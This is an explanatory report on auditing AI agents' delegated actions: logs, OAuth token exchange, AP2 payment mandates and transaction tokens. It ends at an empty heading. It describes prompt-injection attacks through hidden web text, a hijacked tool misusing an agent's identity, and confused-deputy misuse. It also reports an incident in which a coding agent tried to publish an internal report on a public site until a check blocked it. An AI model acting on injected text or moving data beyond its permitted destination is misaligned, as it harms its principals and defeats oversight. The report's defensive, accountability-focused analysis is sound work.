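# Tracing AI Agents' Actions Back to the People Who Authorized Them

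## What has to be traced, and why ordinary logs fall short

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, websites or other programs. People use agents to book travel, pay invoices, write code and publish text, and an agent often hands part of a job to agents run by other companies. Tracing an agent's action means starting from an event, such as a payment, and establishing which person authorized it, in what terms, and through which intermediaries. A customer disputing a charge needs such a trace, as does a security team that cannot tell whether a strange transfer was made by an employee, an employee's agent or an intruder.

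Before agents, tracing a change back to a person usually took only a few steps. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a conventional application ties each logged change to a session, and the session to a logged-in user, all within one organisation. When agents do the work, the same change may pass through a planning agent, a helper agent and a connecting program, each with its own valid identity. The person who asked for the change may be several companies away from the system where it was made.

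### Ana's flight

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example of a booking that goes wrong. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, and it has no official standing so far. In this version of the example, with a name and some prices added, Ana asks her agent for a cheap flight and sets a limit of 300 euros. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. Ana receives a non-cancellable business-class ticket for 1,900 euros.

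Ana wants a refund, and she has to ask a specific party for it. Her own agent may have left the limit out of its message. The agency's agent may have received the limit but treated it as a preference, or the airline's agent may have offered a cheap fare and then issued a different one. Kühlewind and Birkholz observe that Ana cannot tell which of the three agents is at fault unless a record connects her request, the handovers and the purchase.

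### The parties and the basic terms

The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, in this case Ana. The *operator* is whoever runs the agent and can configure or stop it. If a software company hosts Ana's assistant, that company is the operator, but if she runs the program on her own laptop, she is both principal and operator. A *relying party* is a service that receives a request and decides whether to carry it out. The agency is a relying party when it receives a request from Ana's agent, and so is the airline when it receives one from the agency.

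*Authentication* establishes who or what is making a request, and *authorization* determines whether that party may do what it asks. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by checking their passport, while the booking authorizes the guest to enter only room 12. Similarly, an agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a specific purchase. A credential's *scope* is the set of actions it permits.

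*Delegation* is passing authority from one party to another, as when a parent signs a form that lets a grandmother collect a child from school. If the grandmother sends an aunt instead, the authority has passed through a *delegation chain*, and the teacher has to judge whether the parent's permission covers the aunt.

Many tracing methods rely on hashes and digital signatures. A *hash* is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one comma in a contract changes its hash, so two people can check whether their copies match by comparing hashes. A *digital signature* is a value that someone computes from a message with a secret key and that others can check with the matching public key. If a tenant signs a lease this way, the landlord can verify that the holder of the tenant's key signed that exact text, but not that the tenant read it.

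Finally, *prompt injection* is text that an agent reads during a task and follows as if it were an instruction from its principal. A hotel's web page might contain a line in white text on a white background that tells booking agents to choose the most expensive room. The attack works because a language model receives its principal's request and the web page as one body of text, with no enforced boundary between instructions and data. Surapani and colleagues treat it as a failure of authorization, in which the attacker starts the action but the agent carries it out with the principal's authority. If something like this happened to Ana's agent, the person who caused the purchase is not among the parties to the booking.

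### Four links

Kühlewind and Birkholz name four things that an audit has to connect: intent, delegation, authorization and execution.

| Link | Question | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | What did the person want? | A cheap flight, for at most 300 euros |
| Delegation | What authority passed to whom? | What Ana's agent told the agency's agent, and what the agency's agent told the airline's |
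| Authorization | What did the permissions allow at the moment of action? | Whether the limit still stood when the purchase went through |
| Execution | What happened? | The airline issued a business-class ticket for 1,900 euros |

With only evidence of intent and execution, Ana can prove that something went wrong, since 1,900 is more than 300, but she can't tell which of the three agents caused the error. The handover messages help identify it. If the limit appears in what her agent sent to the agency but not in what the agency sent to the airline, the agency's agent lost it.

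Authorization needs separate evidence because permissions change while an agent works. Kühlewind and Birkholz give the example of a procurement agent that manages orders for weeks while policies change and managers grant new approvals. Permissions can also change during a flight search that takes only minutes. Ana's agent may have told her that nothing was available under 300 euros and asked whether it could spend more. If she agreed, her complaint is much weaker, even though her original request still contains the 300-euro limit.

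### What an ordinary log contains

A log is a file to which a program adds an entry whenever something happens. Kühlewind and Birkholz note that the typical entry in payments is an execution event such as "payment executed", with no clear connection to what the customer wanted or approved. The airline's entry for Ana's ticket would probably contain a time, the agency's account, a route, a fare class, an amount and a confirmation of payment. All of this could be accurate, but the entry would omit the limit of 300 euros and, quite possibly, any record of Ana's agent.

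More logging of the same kind does not fix this. If Ana gives her agent the password to her account at the agency and the agent buys a ticket, the agency's log shows Ana buying it. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) explains that every downstream log is the same whether the person acted or an agent used the person's credential. Using a person's credential this way is called *impersonation*, and it leaves the agent out of the record.

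Even when agents have their own identities, the log may not show where a task came from. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives an example in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party add-on to query an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's query, but not that A started the task or that B chose the add-on while running. An investigator who reads this log will identify B as the agent that made the query and may well look no further.

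When an agent acts across company boundaries, no single company holds all the evidence. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), the service that suffers harm can see the actions, the source accounts and the network traffic, while the company that supplies the model has detailed logs tied to customer accounts. Neither can identify the culprit from its own evidence alone, and an outside complaint gives the supplier no efficient way to find the relevant session among the many running at the time. The same difficulty arises with human attackers.

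Even a single organisation can lose track of what its agents do. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that agents may start secondary tasks, create sub-agents and extend delegation chains out of their operators' sight. Tools may also run outside the operator's monitoring. The available logs can be huge and repetitive. Investigators cannot rely on rerunning a task to find out what happened, because the same prompt can lead to different actions each time.

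In one of the agencies' scenarios, the audit log is misleading, which is worse than a missing entry. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. Because all of this happens under the trusted agent's identity, the log looks legitimate, which delays discovery.

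Neely (2026) argues in *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* that an agent asked what it did will give a confident explanation, but that this explanation is worth very little in a dispute. Ana's agent might explain fluently that it passed the limit on, but she would still need the message to show that it did.

### The attribution gap

Surapani and colleagues call it an *attribution gap* when a call passes authentication but nobody can connect it to a task that a human authorized. In Ana's case, the agency checks her agent's credential, the airline checks the credential of the agency's agent, and both checks succeed. The airline's staff still cannot connect the sale to Ana's request, let alone to her limit.

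They consider such a call more dangerous than one that fails authentication because it appears legitimate. That seems right, at least for detection. A competent airline would have refused a request from an unknown sender, and Ana would not have received the ticket she is complaining about. Because the credentials were valid, the mistake went through without anyone looking at it.

In their analysis, three practical difficulties keep the gap open. Investigators have to match events from agents that run at the same time, under different owners, with different log formats. The original task and its limits have to reach the last agent intact, although any agent along the way may summarise or drop them. All the intermediate logs must also still exist and be searchable when someone investigates. If the agency deletes its agents' messages after thirty days and Ana notices the charge after forty,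 the middle of her trace will be missing.

*Who Owns This Agent?* uses the term more narrowly, with "agent attribution gap" meaning the gap between an agent's outward behaviour and its operator. Closing this gap would let the airline identify which company to contact, but not whether Ana had asked for business class.

Closing the gap does not require every party to know who Ana is. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service can establish an agent's authority to act without learning who granted it. The airline needs assurance that someone entitled to approve the purchase did so, which is separate from having Ana's name on the ticket.

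### How many organisations can trace their agents

Only 28% of organisations can trace agent actions to a human sponsor in all the clouds and in-house systems where their agents run, according to a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security non-profit, and the identity software company Strata. Surapani and colleagues, who cite the survey, say that if its sample is representative, accountability is absent in about three-quarters of deployments.

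The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) collected only 285 responses, online, from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata, which sells products for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 28% of respondents could trace agents' actions in all environments, 46% could do so in some, 9% could not do so at all, and 16% were unsure. "Absent in three-quarters of deployments" therefore overstates the result, which also concerns organisations, not deployments. Many respondents also had little to trace yet. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that 40% of organisations had agents in production, 31% were running pilots or tests, and 19% planned to deploy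 agents within a year.

The two sources also word the finding differently. Strata's *CSA SURVEY REPORT 2026* (2026) reports that the 28% can trace actions "back to a human sponsor", while the Alliance's own text has "to a human or system". Under the Alliance's wording, a company that traces a purchase to a scheduled job on a server could answer yes without knowing which employee set up the job. The share that can trace actions to a person may well be below 28%.

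A survey of this kind measures what security staff believe about their own systems, since nobody asked the respondents to trace a real action. Another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), funded by the security company Token Security, collected 418 responses in January 2026 and gives some idea of how far such beliefs can be from the facts. In it, 68% expressed high confidence in their visibility into agents, and 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both shares refer to all respondents, at least half gave both answers. Some may have been confident because they had just found those agents, but that seems unlikely for most of them. The 28% figure does show that, in late 2025, most of the professionals who answered did not think their organisation could trace its agents everywhere.

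### Where the demand for traceability comes from

In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that society needs "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents are used. One of their examples was an agent buying plane tickets on a booking site. They examined identifiers that mark an agent's involvement, real-time monitoring, and activity logs that investigators could consult after an incident. Agents at the time sometimes struggled with simple tasks, so the argument rested largely on what they might become.

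By 2026 the calls came from people concerned about working agents. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that without a record of how an outcome came about, each party blames another when harm occurs. On 1 May CISA (2026), the American civilian agency, announced guidance in which it and the other five cyber security agencies recommended unified audit logs for all interactions between agents. Later that month Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, asked for an IETF session on the subject. The IETF (2026) declined the request in July, but an AUDIT session took place at its later meeting in San Francisco, which Flanagan attended.

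On 24 November 2026 an Australian parliamentary committee recommended, in Neely's summary, that the law be able to hold people or companies accountable for tasks that agents carry out in their place. Neely connects this to contested deals, where the first thing anyone asks for is the mandate, which shows who authorized the deal and within what limits. A business that works on paper can produce a signed form, but many that use agents have only a chat log and the agent's own summary.

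## Recording what the human authorized

An investigator looking into Ana's flight first needs to know her *intent*, which is what she wanted, but cannot observe it directly. The investigator has to rely on evidence of her instruction, her consent and the authorization, which can differ from one another and from her intent. Her *instruction* is what she said, her *consent* is what she agreed to when asked, and the *authorization* is what the system then permitted. Suppose Ana wants to visit a friend in Lisbon on 12 June and may have to cancel.

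| | In Ana's case | Does the 1,900-euro ticket fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | A cheap trip to Lisbon that she can cancel | No |
| Instruction | "Find me a cheap flight to Lisbon on 12 June, 300 euros at most" | No |
| Consent | Her agent asked "Book Lisbon, 12 June, with this agency?" and she tapped Approve | Arguably, since the question mentioned no price |
| Authorization | Her card settings at the agency allow purchases up to 5,000 euros | Yes |

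The agency can point to Ana's approval and card settings, and Ana can point to her message. A smaller mistake would be harder to prove. A non-cancellable economy ticket for 280 euros would have matched the instruction, the consent and the authorization, and gone against only her intent, which she hadn't told anyone.

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use a flight purchase to show why an instruction is a weak limit. A user could paste credit card details into the prompt and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but the budget would hold only if the model behaved reliably and nobody attacked it. They prefer to have the booking service store the card and enforce an explicit spending limit, so that the agent's authorization matches the user's instruction.

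### Prompts, clicks and permissions

An *intent record* is a stored statement of what the principal asked for or approved. The simplest is the raw prompt, which the operator logs with a time and an account. Usually nobody signs it, so Ana has to trust that the operator hasn't changed it. The prompt preserves her wording, including "cheap", but it doesn't show how the agent understood that wording, and the agency may never see the prompt. If her last message was "yes, that one", an investigator also needs the list she was answering. The log must also keep Ana's text separate from text the agent read elsewhere, or a line planted in a hotel's web page may later look like her request.

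A click on an approval request may leave even less, perhaps an account, a time and an identifier for the action. The operator's system writes this entry, and Ana signs nothing. The main thing missing is a record of what the screen showed her. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company's two approvers can approve payments on a screen that does not match the file the company then sends. A payee's account number can also change after someone has approved the invoice. The paper proposes computing a hash from the payer, payee, amount and other details and tying the approval to that hash, so that any material change produces a mismatch. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues work for ChainIT, which sells such a system, but the technique does not depend on its product. Even if the hash matched, Ana would need a record of the displayed text to show that nobody had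 told her about the fare conditions.

A structured permission puts the request into fields that a service can check. OAuth, the standard behind screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar, traditionally describes permissions with short labels such as "payments", which can't specify a 300-euro limit. The 2023 IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396) lets an app send structured entries, each with a type and fields such as permitted actions, an amount or a payee. Ana's agent could request a "flight purchase" of up to 300 euros. An authorization server, the service that handles permissions for the agency, would show her the request and, if she agreed, issue the agent a token with that limit.

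The server can sign the token, but Ana signs nothing, so the record is the server's statement that she agreed. It leaves out her original sentence and any wish the agency has no field for. Each service can define its own types, so her bank may describe the same limit differently. South and colleagues propose a method for translating permissions in ordinary language into access rules that auditors can inspect. The translation can easily change the meaning, so a useful record would keep both Ana's sentence and the resulting rule.

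### A signed mandate, step by step

A *mandate* in this technical sense is a signed statement of what an agent may do. The agent can show it to several parties, who each verify it. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards.

The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, defines two mandates. The *Checkout Mandate* goes to the merchant and covers what the agent may buy. The *Payment Mandate* covers how much the agent may pay, to whom and with which card. This second mandate goes to the merchant's payment processor and to the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment (Ana's digital wallet, for example). The merchant signs the final basket, and both mandates for the purchase contain a hash of it, so an attacker who steals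 Ana's payment approval cannot use it for a different basket.

If Ana is present, she sees the final basket and approves both mandates for that one purchase. AP2 calls these *closed* mandates. If she is going to be away, she approves *open* mandates, which contain limits for a purchase that the agent will complete later. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes the purchase roughly as follows:

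1. Ana describes the task. Her agent drafts the two open mandates and has to repeat back to her what it thinks it should buy.
2. A *trusted surface*, which is a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows her the mandates. She confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface has them signed. They contain the agent's public key, so that only her agent can use them, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
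3. Ana leaves. The agent finds a flight, and the agency signs a basket containing it.
4. The agent prepares closed mandates for that basket and signs them with its own key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate behind it.
5. The wallet checks the payment against Ana's limits and releases a payment token. The agency checks the basket against her limits on what to buy. The agent reveals to each of them only the limits they need.
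6. The agency and the payment processor return signed receipts, whether they accept or refuse. The agent must not use the same open mandates for another purchase unless it has received a refusal.

If the agency cannot tell whether a basket meets Ana's limits, it can return an error that brings her back to approve the purchase herself.

AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a potential attacker. A manipulated agent can still choose a bad flight, but the signed limits cap the damage. With a 300-euro limit in her mandate, Ana's wallet should have refused to pay 1,900 euros.

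AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two ways to sign a mandate. Ana can sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, such as her bank, or the company that provides her agent can sign with its own key after showing her the mandate and obtaining her consent. The second way is easier for Ana because she needs no credential in advance, but it provides weaker evidence if she later disagrees with the company, since the proof of her consent would be the company's own signature. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key out of the agent's reach, which helps against a manipulated agent but does little against a careless or dishonest company.

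In a dispute, whoever holds the mandates and receipts can recompute the hashes and check that the documents belong together. AP2 does not yet specify how long anyone must keep them, how Ana could retrieve them or how a dispute process should use them. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, lists what such a process has to establish: what the user authorized, what the agent was allowed to do and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. Mandates can provide good evidence of this for prices and payees, but weaker evidence for wishes that are harder to express in a data field.

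### Ana's request as a mandate

AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit on a basket, permitted merchants and permitted items. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight for payments, including an amount range, permitted payees and a range of dates. Written with these, Ana's request looks like this:

| What Ana wants | Entry in the open mandates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| To spend at most 300 euros | `payment.amount_range`: EUR, maximum 30000 | Later charges, such as a bag fee at the airport |
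| To buy from this agency | `checkout.allowed_merchants` and `payment.allowed_payees`: the agency | The terms on which the agency buys from the airline |
| One seat to Lisbon on 12 June | `checkout.line_items`: one of three listed tickets | Suitable tickets that the agent did not list |
| A cheap fare | None | A 299-euro ticket passes even if another costs 120 |
| The option to cancel | None | A non-cancellable ticket passes |

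The maximum is supposed to be in whole cents, so 30000 means 300 euros, but one example in AP2's documentation gives a maximum of 100.50. A developer who followed that example and wrote 300 would limit Ana to three euros.

The item limit uses product identifiers, so Ana's agent has to search for tickets before she signs. If the agent leaves out the item limit, the mandates also allow it to buy 290 euros' worth of travel insurance from the same agency. The agency could ask Ana to confirm the purchase, but AP2 does not require it to.

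An earlier version of AP2 stored more of what a person wanted. Its "intent mandate" included the request in plain words, such as "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", and a field requiring that the purchase be refundable. The current version defines neither as a limit. The benefit is that every limit now has a fixed test that a merchant's software can run, and no such test exists for "cool". But Ana's own words are lost unless someone also keeps the prompt.

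Refundability would be easy to test, and AP2 lets developers define new limits. However, a merchant whose software does not recognise a limit must treat it as failed. Ana's agent could therefore insist on a cancellable ticket only at agencies whose software recognises that limit. The signed basket may still help her, because it can include the terms of sale. AP2's sample basket, for a pair of sneakers, contains the entry "30-day returns". A similar entry could prove that the agency sold Ana a non-cancellable ticket, but not that she wanted a cancellable one.

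AP2 also leaves out how one shopping agent would pass a mandate to another.

### How far an action is from a human decision

Even with a perfect record, "Ana authorized it" can mean several things. She may have chosen the ticket herself, or she may have set up a rule a year ago and forgotten about it. A trace is more useful if it grades each action by how directly it followed from a human decision.

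| Grade | Example | What the trace should return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | Ana approves a specific ticket for 280 euros and her agent buys it | Ana, the ticket, the time and the text she saw |
| Within granted discretion | Ana approves limits and her agent picks a ticket within them | Ana, the limits, and that the agent made the choice |
| Under a standing instruction | Ana lets her agent buy a train ticket every month for a year | Ana, the date and terms of the instruction, and whether it was still in force |
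| Intended by no one | Text on a hotel's web page leads the agent to book a suite | "No human authorized this", and the task during which it happened |

AP2 can express permission to buy the monthly train ticket. A recurrence limit sets how often the agent may reuse a Payment Mandate and, optionally, how many times, while a budget caps the total. To check the seventh purchase, both the wallet and an investigator need records of the previous six. The mandate alone would not show that the agent had bought two tickets in March. Standing instructions can also outlast the authority of the person who gave them. If an employee who set up a weekly order has since changed jobs, the trace should return their name and show that they no longer had the authority.

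An AI agent can take an action that nobody intended. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, describes an incident inside the company in which its coding agent, Claude Code, failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. If the report had been published, a tracing system that always returned a name would have identified the person who requested the upload as the one who published it, even though they had asked for the report to go to an internal drive.

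An investigation must be able to conclude that no human authorized an action. This is a stronger claim than "no authorization found", which may only mean that someone deleted a log. To support the stronger claim, investigators need the complete instructions, limits and approvals for the task, so they can show that none of them covers the action. Who has to pay for the damage is a separate question.

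Approvals can make these grades hard to tell apart. Suppose the text on the hotel's page leads Ana's agent to propose the suite, and she taps Approve without reading. The trace should show that she approved the suite but never asked for it. The weight her approval deserves depends on how carefully people read such requests.

### Whether an approval shows that anyone looked

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes part of the problem to *approval fatigue*, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The high approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, since most commands are routine and a careful reader would approve most of them too.

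A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automated check, "auto mode", blocked 89% of the same commands.

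An investigator with only the approval logs from that study would find 910 people who had apparently authorized something dangerous, though most of them probably never noticed it.

These results call for caution because Anthropic was arguing for auto mode, which it made the default for many customers that month. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also does not explain how the vendor chose when to make the switch, so the drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between testers with longer and shorter sessions. Still, even tripling the 13.6% would leave most of the dangerous commands approved.

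Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. People chose their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kind of work they did. But the 6.3% figure suggests that a session under human approval can still include serious harmful actions that the user did not explicitly request.

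Many people also let agents run commands without asking them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a request. Some rules allow any command, and many others let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which gives it nearly the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In these cases, the person authorized the command only by agreeing beforehand not to be asked about it.

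### Fewer approvals, better placed

Approvals might mean more if agents asked for fewer of them and saved them for decisions people can judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who lets the agent write code without asking him but switches back to manual approval for work that affects other teams. When the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, Kai checks each review before it goes out. Similarly, in Blackburn and colleagues' payment system, an agent can pay freely within its limits, but a person must biometrically approve the exact transaction if it involves a new payee, a higher amount or an irreversible payment method.

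This seems right, although the evidence is indirect. People may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step. Fatigue explains only part of the failure in Anthropic's study, since testers early in a session still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Asking less often would probably not have been enough, and the requests would also have to be easier to judge. Ana does not need to approve every page her agent opens, but a single request that reads "business class, 1,900 euros, no refund" would give her a fair chance to refuse.

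Asking people to approve fewer actions also changes what the records have to contain. If software allows routine actions automatically, more of them fall under the discretion a person has granted the agent, and there is no individual approval to record. The log then has to show which automated check allowed the action, which rules the check applied, and who turned it on.

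## Passing authority from person to agent to sub-agent

After Ana approves a purchase, her agent usually shows the agency an *access token*, a string of characters that an authorization server issues and a program sends with each request. Many access tokens are signed lists of *claims*, which are statements about details such as whom the token concerns, which service it is for, what it permits and when it expires. Many are also *bearer* tokens, which work for whoever holds them. A token lets Ana give her agent access without giving it her password, and that access can be limited to booking flights.

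### One purchase, two possible log entries

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, distinguish two ways for an agent to use Ana's authority. Their document, also known as RFC 8693, is an adopted IETF standard. With impersonation, the agent's token identifies only Ana, and the agency cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it represents her. The agency's log might then contain one of these entries:

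```
Impersonation   10:00:12  user=ana                       buy_ticket  1900 EUR
Delegation      10:00:12  user=ana  actor=ana-assistant  buy_ticket  1900 EUR
```

An investigator can use the delegation entry to see whose records to ask for next. The entry also lets the agency block a faulty assistant without locking Ana out of her account.

Impersonation can still be tightly restricted. Jones and colleagues mention limits on scope and time, and even single-use tokens. An agent with such a token could do little damage, but the log would show only Ana.

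### How token exchange works

RFC 8693 defines how a program trades one token for another. Suppose that Ana's agent, the agency and the airline all trust the same authorization server, which is a generous assumption. Ana's agent has already made one exchange and sent the agency a token with Ana in the `sub` (subject) claim and itself in the `act` (actor) claim. The agency's agent now needs a token for the airline:

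1. The agency's agent sends the server an exchange request. It includes the token from Ana's agent as the `subject_token` and its own token as the `actor_token`. It also names the airline as the target and asks for a scope, such as `flights.book`.
2. The server authenticates the agency's agent, validates both tokens and applies its own policy. If the token from Ana's agent has a `may_act` claim, which names a party that may act for her, the server can check the agency's agent against it.
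3. The server returns a new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds. If the server granted a different scope from the one requested, it has to say so.
4. The agency's agent shows the new token to the airline.

After these two hops, the contents of the token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example",
  "aud": "https://airline.example",
  "exp": 1780394460,
  "sub": "ana",
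  "scope": "flights.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agency.example/agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://ana-assistant.example/agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The server (`iss`) issued this token for use at the airline (`aud`), and Ana is still its subject. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the agency's agent, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Each further hop would add another nested `act` claim.

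The 300-euro limit is missing, because `flights.book` is only a label and the server added no structured permission.

RFC 8693 does not even require tokens to identify the agents. A request may omit the `actor_token`, and the server decides whether to issue a token that identifies both parties. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have tokens that identify only Ana.

### Why nobody checks the earlier actors

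Under RFC 8693, the airline may consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when it decides whether to accept the request. Earlier actors are "informational only". Even if the airline knew that attackers had taken over Ana's agent, it could not use the inner `act` claim as grounds to refuse the purchase.

The rule makes the history less reliable as evidence. People often notice a wrong scope because a legitimate request fails. But if a server drops the inner claim or fills it in wrongly, the airline still issues the ticket, and the error may go unnoticed until an investigator needs the history.

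The investigator also has to trust the server that issued the last token. A relying party can often see a chain of actors, but without separately signed evidence from the earlier hops, it must trust the latest issuer to have kept that chain intact. *OAuth Actor Receipts*, a proposed addition to OAuth, addresses this problem.

Different companies may also record the same delegation history differently. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that RFC 8693 permits nested actors but has no common rules for building, extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. For example, RFC 8693 does not specify whether an agent that makes two exchanges in a row should appear twice. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) describes a similar inconsistency between token types.

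### Handing on less authority at each step

Delegation is safer if no party can hand on more authority than it holds. Suppose the permissions for Ana's flight shrink like this:

| Handover | Permissions |
|---|---|
| Ana to her agent | {search flights, read her calendar, buy one ticket for up to 300 euros} |
| Her agent to the agency's agent | {search flights, buy one ticket for up to 300 euros} |
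| The agency's agent to the airline's agent | {buy one ticket for up to 280 euros} |

Each set is a subset of the one above it. The 280-euro limit is narrower than the 300-euro limit because the higher limit allows every purchase that the lower one does. A 1,900-euro ticket is outside Ana's original set, so it is also outside every later set, no matter how many agents handle the request.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) calls this narrowing *attenuation* and argues that a relying party should be able to verify the narrowing from the authority it receives. With RFC 8693, a server can have a policy of only narrowing the scope, but the airline cannot check that the server followed it, because the token contains only the latest scope and the `act` claims contain only identities.

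Under Reece's requirements, conditions should also survive each handover. If Ana's permission requires fresh human approval for non-refundable tickets, later agents may add conditions but must not remove that one.

Even a narrow permission can let an agent act on the wrong person's property. The agency's agent may be allowed to cancel bookings for thousands of customers, but when it acts for Ana, it should be able to cancel only hers. Reece therefore wants services to check both whether the agent may perform this type of action and whether its principal is entitled to the specific booking. If a service checks only the first, someone can trick the agent into using its authority on another customer's booking, which makes the agent a *confused deputy*.

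### Designs that record more

Several designs would record more than nested `act` claims do. They differ in who signs the record and in whether a service can check it *offline*, meaning with keys it already has and without contacting anyone. An IETF working group has adopted the draft on transaction tokens, but the individual drafts in the table are proposals that no working group has adopted.

| Design | Who signs | Offline check | Can authority only narrow? | Standing |
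|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Usually the authorization server | Yes, for signed tokens | Only if the server's policy ensures it | Standard since 2020 |
| Transaction tokens | One token service per trust domain | Yes | The token stays the same along the chain | Working-group draft |
| Actor chain | The authorization server, optionally each actor too | Yes for the token; the actors' proofs must also be available | Depends on the server, as in token exchange | Individual draft |
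| Intent chain | Each agent and each filter | No, a full check needs a registry | It records content and grants no authority | Individual draft |
| Human Delegation Provenance | The issuer, for every agent | Yes | No, and it grants no authority | Individual draft |

The academic proposal by South and colleagues strengthens the handover from Ana to her agent. Ana issues a signed credential that identifies her, the agent and the agent's permissions. The credential lets a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person and that the agent has the necessary permissions. A service with the right public keys can check the signatures by itself, but it needs up-to-date information to know whether Ana has withdrawn the credential. The permissions limit what her agent can do at services that enforce them. Ana could also issue separate credentials for work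 and private life, so that an agent filling in her personal forms could not use documents from her employer.

*Transaction tokens* are used inside one *trust domain*, a group of systems with common security controls, such as those of a single organisation. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes a service that swaps an incoming access token for a signed internal one. When the agency's request reaches the airline, this service would issue a token with Ana's identity and details of the request. The airline's seating and payment programs would receive the same token, and each could check it. The tokens last minutes at most. The working group planned to submit the draft for final approval in December 2026.

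A transaction token that names Ana does not prove that she asked for anything. A program inside the airline can start a transaction on a schedule and request a token for a user it has chosen, without receiving a token from outside. This is useful for sending Ana a flight reminder, but an investigator would have to find out what started the transaction before attributing it to her.

*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the design to chains of agents. The token service replaces the token each time one agent hands over to another. Each new token identifies the same user and the same agent that obtained the original access token, while a separate field records the current agent and the number of hops. If an agent works on its own initiative, the `sub` claim typically names the agent, so the token alone would not be enough to trace the action to a person. This individual draft was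 due to expire on 23 November 2026.

Prasad and colleagues build their *actor chain* on token exchange. In its "declared" form, investigators rely on the authorization server's assertion that the chain is complete. In the "verified" form, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, linked to the steps before it. If the agency denied any part in Ana's purchase, the airline could point to a proof signed with the agency's key. A company can reveal the whole chain, part of it or only the current actor. Prasad and colleagues also expect some services to base access decisions on earlier actors, which plain RFC 8693 does not allow.

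None of this shows what the agents told each other. *Cryptographically Verifiable Intent Chain for AI Agent Content Provenance* (Krishnan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a companion record in which each agent signs a hash of what it received and a hash of what it produced. Filters that check or change messages between agents do the same. Each output hash should match the next input hash, so a mismatch reveals an unrecorded change between two steps. If an agent had signed the hash of a harmful instruction, its operator could no longer claim that a filter had inserted it.

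The entries go into a registry, and the token contains only a *Merkle root*, a single hash computed from all of them. A full check therefore needs both the registry and a saved copy of the token. In Ana's dispute, someone must also have kept the messages, since no one can tell from a hash whether a message mentioned 300 euros. The name "intent chain" is a little misleading, because the chain records what agents wrote and received, which may differ a lot from what Ana wanted. The draft was due to expire in September 2026.

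### A signed history of how agents read the request

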